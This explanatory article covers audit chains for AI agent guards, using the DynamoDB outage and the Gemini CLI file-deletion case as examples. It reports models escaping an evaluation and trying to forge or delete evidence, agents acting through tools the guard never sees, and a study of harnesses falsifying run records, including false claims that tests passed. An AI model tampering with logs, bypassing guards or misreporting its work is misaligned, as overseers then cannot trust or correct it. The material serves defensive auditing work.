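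A condition on the plan's version would have stopped it. That condition would need an exception for deliberate rollbacks, because the team also wanted operators to be able to return to an earlier plan. The clean-up, which chose plans by age, also needed to check that no endpoint was using a plan before deleting it. The old plan would then have stayed in place until the next update replaced it.

The designers had considered that an Enactor might briefly reinstall an older plan, and thought this harmless because all updates were idempotent and a newer plan would soon follow. But they had not expected the reinstalled plan to be old enough for the clean-up to delete. Automatic correction also failed because each update had to save a pointer to the previously active plan for use in a rollback. That plan no longer existed and the code couldn't handle its absence, so every later update failed until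 engineers repaired the records by hand.

Testing would probably not have caught the fault. Howard says a unit test could run a million times without producing this sequence of events. After the outage, the team built a formal model and found that the original design was correct, but the running code had diverged from it over the years. A proof about a guard's design can likewise stop applying to the running code if nobody checks that the code still matches the design.

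The engineers also had trouble reconstructing the events. They had to line up megabytes of logs from three systems, and Howard says the logs didn't form a good audit trail because people had added entries over the years for other purposes. The DNS records had random identifiers that tired people found hard to tell apart. One alarm pointed directly at the cause but got lost among hundreds of others. An AI assistant helped narrow the search, although the first failure it found was an effect of the fault and occurred after the outage had begun. The team had a validated fix by October 22 and installed it in all regions by October 28.

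This is the best documented of the cases, because the operator explained the mechanism in detail and later clarified its vague wording about "unusual delays". Howard says the locking system had run for years, but a failure rate still can't be calculated, because neither account records how often a slow Enactor had installed an old plan without consequences.

### How Gemini CLI lost a user's files

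In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out AI coding tools, asked Google's Gemini CLI to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. According to Gupta's analysis, reported in WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent didn't detect the failure and started moving the files.

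On Windows, a command that moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file instead. Suppose an agent tries to move a.txt, b.txt and c.txt to a missing folder called "new". The first command renames a.txt to "new". The second renames b.txt to "new", overwriting the contents of a.txt, and the third does the same with c.txt, so only the contents of c.txt survive. When the user, Gupta, asked the agent to undo the moves, it looked for the files in a folder that had never existed.

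No other process interfered, and the agent was wrong about the folder from the start. The case is closer to an uncertain write than to a stale check, because the agent continued without confirming what its first command had done. A path rule would not have helped, since every move stayed within a permitted directory.

Gupta recommends that an agent read back the result of each such command, and here checking the disk once would have revealed the missing folder. A move command that refuses to replace an existing file would protect the files better, because it doesn't depend on the model checking. With that command, the second move would have failed and all three files would have survived, one of them under the wrong name.

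The evidence comes from one user. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to Gupta's bug report and a log of the commands, but it describes the loss as reported and alleged, and WinBuzzer quotes no reply from Google. Much of the attention went to the agent's confession, quoted by Slashdot, which blamed "gross incompetence" and the failed command. The confession adds little evidence because the model generated it after the loss by reviewing its own commands. Gupta's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the one file that remained.

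## What an audit chain adds to a guard, and what it cannot show

Amazon's engineers had megabytes of logs to help them reconstruct the DynamoDB outage, but a user of the example guard has only the number in count.txt. Suppose the user opens notes.md on Monday and finds the agent's version A, while a colleague remembers saving version B. If count.txt contains 42, nobody can work out from that what happened.

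All of the user's sessions share the counter, so it doesn't show which session wrote the file. The guard never reads notes.md, so it has no record of the version that the write replaced. It counts up to four attempts as one write, so a retry looks the same as a first attempt. It doesn't store its decisions, so if somebody has changed the rules since Friday, the user can't find out which rule allowed the write.

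The harness's transcript may fill some of these gaps, but it won't show retries, because the guard's retry loop runs inside the wrapper. Even if the storage service received four requests, the transcript will show one call and one success.

### What a useful entry contains

A log can mention every action and still be useless if its entries omit key details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but leaves out the query and the returned data. The paper therefore measures separately how many of the relevant actions appear in the log and whether each entry has enough fields to reconstruct the action.

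For the example guard, these fields would answer the questions about notes.md:

| Field | Example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number and time | 212, Friday 16:02:31 | The order of the entries |
| User, session and agent | Ana, session 7, helper agent 2 | Who wrote |
| Action and attempt | Action 58, attempt 2 | Whether the write was a retry |
| Exact arguments | Path and hash of the new text | What the agent asked for |
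| Version read and version replaced | Hashes of the old text and of version B | Whether the write erased somebody's edit |
| Decision, rule and rule version | Allowed under the path and count rules, version 3 | Which rule allowed the write |
| Outcome | Success, unknown or failed | Whether the file changed |

The two version fields show the colleague's save even though the colleague's editor never goes through the guard. If the agent read one version and its write replaced another, somebody saved the file in between. The storage service should report which version the write replaced, because a guard that looks this up just before the write can miss a save made after the lookup. A hash only identifies the lost text, so recovering it still requires a copy.

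*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adds fields for human approvals, the documents the agent had consulted, the versions of its code, and the agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy. In one invented incident, searching the text of a plain log for guardrail checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one. The researchers designed both the incident and the queries, but the advantage of separate fields is plausible.

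### Logging the intention first and the outcome afterwards

If a guard logs a write only afterwards, a crash between the write and the log entry leaves a changed file with no record of the change. If it logs the write only beforehand, nobody can tell from the log whether the write happened. The guard therefore needs two entries, an *intention* before the call and an *outcome* after it. Databases use the same idea, called write-ahead logging, to recover from crashes. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents at Meta, where an agent can't carry out an action until the log has durably stored the intention.

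If the audit chain records an intention but no outcome after a crash, the write may or may not have happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) recommends giving the model "outcome unknown, check before repeating" as a substitute result for such a call. Joshi tested this by killing a harness called Crewroom at fixed points and restarting it. Crewroom hands each entry to the operating system, so the entry survives if the harness crashes but may not survive a power failure. Forcing every entry onto the disk would protect it in both cases, but takes longer.

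An outcome entry can also be wrong. In all three trials where Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in Crewroom, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work. A guard should log a timeout as "unknown" because the call may still finish, and it should give every retry its own pair of entries. It should also store the service's reply, not just the agent's summary, since agents often report success after a duplicate.

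An Internet-Draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, proposes a similar pair of records. One contains a hash of the exact request that somebody authorized, and the other contains a hash of the request that the system recorded as sent. If the hashes differ, the approval did not cover the action.

### Building a chain of three entries

A log in an ordinary file is easy to alter. An *audit chain* makes many alterations visible by linking each entry to the one before with a SHA-256 hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

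If *e*<sub>i</sub> is the entry with sequence number *i*, its hash is

*h*<sub>i</sub> = SHA-256(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, *i*, *e*<sub>i</sub>).

The starting value *h*<sub>0</sub> is fixed, for example as a row of zeros. A log of the retry on notes.md might begin like this:

| *i* | Entry | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attempt 1: about to write version A to notes.md | *h*<sub>1</sub> = SHA-256(*h*<sub>0</sub>, 1, *e*<sub>1</sub>) |
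| 2 | Attempt 1: timed out, outcome unknown | *h*<sub>2</sub> = SHA-256(*h*<sub>1</sub>, 2, *e*<sub>2</sub>) |
| 3 | Attempt 2: about to write version A to notes.md | *h*<sub>3</sub> = SHA-256(*h*<sub>2</sub>, 3, *e*<sub>3</sub>) |

To check the log, a program starts from *h*<sub>0</sub>, recomputes each hash and compares it with the stored one. Every program that writes or checks the log must encode entries the same way, because a different field order would change the hash and cause a false alarm.

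If somebody changes entry 2 to "failed, nothing written", its recomputed hash no longer matches *h*<sub>2</sub>. If they also replace *h*<sub>2</sub>, the check fails at entry 3, because *h*<sub>3</sub> depends on the old *h*<sub>2</sub>. Deleting entry 2 leaves a gap in the numbering, and renumbering entry 3 to hide the gap changes its hash.

Deleting entry 3 from the end leaves a valid chain of two entries but removes the evidence of the retry. An editor can also change entry 2 and recompute both *h*<sub>2</sub> and *h*<sub>3</sub>, which produces a valid chain with a false history. Anyone can compute these hashes because SHA-256 uses no secret.

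### Storing the latest hash elsewhere

Both tricks fail if somebody has *anchored* the log by storing the number 3 and the hash *h*<sub>3</sub> where the editor can't change them. A shortened log then has no entry 3, and a rewritten log has a different hash there. The anchor could be in storage that forbids overwriting or with another organization. An editor can still remove or rewrite any entries newer than the anchor.

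Bindschaedler and colleagues tested an audit chain by altering a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of ten edits, nine of ten deletions and all ten changes of order. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last entry because no later entry referred to it. These rates apply only when the editor leaves the later hashes unchanged, and an editor who recomputed them all would have gone undetected every time.

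An agent that can write to the disk holding the audit log could edit the log itself. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to outside systems. Independent investigators documented attempts to forge, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts.

Agent Flight Recorder anchors entries to a public blockchain in batches of 100, because anchoring each one separately would be slow. It hashes every entry in a batch, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, which is the root of a Merkle tree. The recorder combines each root with the one from the previous batch and stores the result on the blockchain. An auditor can then confirm that an entry belongs to a batch using about seven other hashes, without seeing the other 99 entries.

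Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 entries in this way costs $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one entry per second, up to 100 seconds of the log would lack an anchor. They consider a blockchain worthwhile only when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral record keeper. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough.

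### Why two writers can fork the chain

The latest hash is shared state, like the number in count.txt. Suppose two copies of the guard read *h*<sub>3</sub> and each append an entry numbered 4. Both entries survive, but both follow entry 3, so the chain has *forked*. A checking program then reports a break although nobody has tampered with anything. If this happens often, people will stop taking such reports seriously.

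Atomic appends don't prevent a fork, because each writer must read the previous hash before composing its entry, and two writers can read the same one. As with the counter, a lock must cover the whole update, from reading the last hash to appending the entry, but not the tool call. Entries from different calls may then be interleaved in the log, which is another reason to number the actions.

A database can reject a second entry with the same number, so the writer whose entry was rejected has to read the new hash and try again. Or all entries can go through one process. In *L3M* (2026), a harness for agents that extend their own abilities, one "sequencer" writes the log, while the tools run separately and report back to it.

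A log with a single writer needs protection against a second copy of that writer. Joshi lists two harness processes appending to one log as a failure to test for, and suggests a lock or a lease. LogAct also covers a replacement taking over while the old process is still running. The new process appends an entry that puts it in charge, and every reader ignores any intentions the old process appends after that entry.

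Somebody could also deliberately fork a log and show people different versions, each valid by itself. In the Agent Flight Recorder test, checking the chain alone exposed none of ten such forks, while comparison with the anchors exposed all ten.

### Two systems that keep a chain

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, presents a guard that runs on a separate machine, where the agent has no credentials. The guard adds each decision to a chain of the kind shown above before any side effect occurs. Its checking program reports the first break and whether it is due to a missing number, a wrong link or an altered entry. Operators can also fetch the latest hash and anchor it elsewhere. Kodathala acknowledges that without this anchor, a privileged user could rewrite the whole log undetected.

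By default, aiAuthZ only decides whether to allow a tool call and leaves the harness to run the tool, so an "allow" entry in the audit chain doesn't show whether a write happened. If several copies of aiAuthZ run at once, they also need one shared store for their rate-limit counters.

Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, including two encrypted database writes. That seems too short to include all of the logging, because Agent Flight Recorder took a median of 0.0476 milliseconds just to record an event, compared with 0.0203 for plain logging. Each entry also took up 512 bytes instead of 272. About one entry in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close and sign a batch. Most of these measurements used synthetic data, with only 38 events from real agent runs.

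An audit chain adds little overhead for a coding agent. With two entries per call, an average session in the *TraceLab* data (101 tool calls) would add about 100 kilobytes to the log and take about 10 milliseconds of processing at the median speed.

### Why an intact log can be incomplete

An audit chain protects only the entries written to it. Kodathala connected aiAuthZ to two agent harnesses and left their built-in tools switched on. The model then carried out the sensitive action with a built-in tool, and the call did not pass through the guard. The chain remained valid but had no entry for the action.

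Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that no inspection of an agent's own log can rule out that the agent left an action out of it. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve every email. In one history, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with approval. In another, it also sends *c* without approval and doesn't log it. The log is the same in both histories, so any method that reads only the log must reach the same verdict. Since the agent complied in the first history and broke the rule in the second, the only verdict that isn't wrong in either is "undecidable". Signing or anchoring the log doesn't change this, because the missing email alters none of the entries.

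Comparing an audit log with a second record can reveal activity the log doesn't cover. In a hypothetical example, a signed log lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The gateway record shows that the log doesn't cover everything sent from the account, but it doesn't show who sent the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account.

Proving a violation requires less evidence than proving compliance. One authenticated email is enough to show that the agent broke the policy if a complete record of approvals contains none for that email. Showing that the agent always complied requires a record that would reveal any omitted email. For notes.md, the lack of a Friday evening write in the guard's log doesn't by itself prove that the agent made none, but the storage service's own log of writes could reveal one.

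In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified the coding harness aider to write false records of its own runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a paragraph claiming that all the tests had passed. The harness's own hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, but comparing its records with a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28 falsehoods.

The first half of this result follows from the design, because a chain computed by the harness covers whatever the harness writes. The second half came from an easy test, since Dai and colleagues had planted the falsehoods themselves. A later test is stronger evidence. The researchers fixed the comparison rules before running three harnesses a total of 84 times with another company's model, and then altered copies of the records. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the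 84 original records.

In the outside log, a proxy records everything that passes between the harness and the model, and a second program records process starts and file changes. The second program is needed because a harness can also deceive the model. In 11 runs, a modified harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it. The proxy recorded the false result, but the exit code of the test process showed in all 11 runs that the test had failed.

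Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. The unmodified SWE-agent harness left 37 of 412 tool calls out of its records. It had refused at least 35 of the missing calls, usually because the model had sent several at once, so those gaps hide what the model tried to do but no completed actions. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found no record in any of them that an outsider could check independently.

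Whoever runs the outside log could still falsify it, so Dai and colleagues compared their log with the model provider's stored copies of 708 model calls. All 708 matched.

### Whether heavier logging is worth it

More logging adds costs and noise, like the hundreds of alarms during the DynamoDB outage. Brömme, who favors external logs, agrees that anchoring every message would be wasteful and suggests choosing events by risk. External actions and approvals might need to be anchored at once, while routine messages could be anchored later in batches. The example guard could then log only writes, as long as each entry records the version the agent had read.

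Privacy is a harder problem, because a log of exact arguments can contain customers' names or the full text of a file. Deleting an entry would break the chain. Kodathala encrypts the sensitive content and stores it beside the chain, which contains only hashes and decisions, so the operator can later erase the content and the chain remains valid. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each entry with its own key, so an auditor can read some entries without access to the rest. But to erase an entry permanently, the operator must also deal with the batch key, because anyone who has it could derive the entry's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that such erasure satisfies European privacy law.

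Another objection is that a log doesn't prevent harm. An audit chain would not have saved version B, whereas versioned storage would have let the colleague restore it. The intention entries do help prevent further damage, because a restarted harness can use them to identify which writes are uncertain. They can also block work. If the disk is full and the guard can't record an intention entry, it must either refuse the write or allow it without a record.

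Backups and a plain log of intentions and outcomes provide most of the benefit for one person working on local files. An audit chain adds little if that person can rewrite it and nobody else needs to trust it. It is more useful when the agent could alter the log, or when a customer or another company may later dispute what happened.

### What European law requires

Some organizations will have to keep logs in any case. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. MCP Blog (2026) summarizes these as events relevant to risks and modifications, monitoring after release, and monitoring of the system's operation. It gives the minimum retention period under Articles 19 and 26 as six months.

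These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products.

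Article 12 does not require a hash chain. Zhao and colleagues add that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. So a system could record events automatically and still leave an auditor unable to tell whether the log is complete. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, so Article 12 probably wouldn't cover an agent that only corrects dates in a user's notes.
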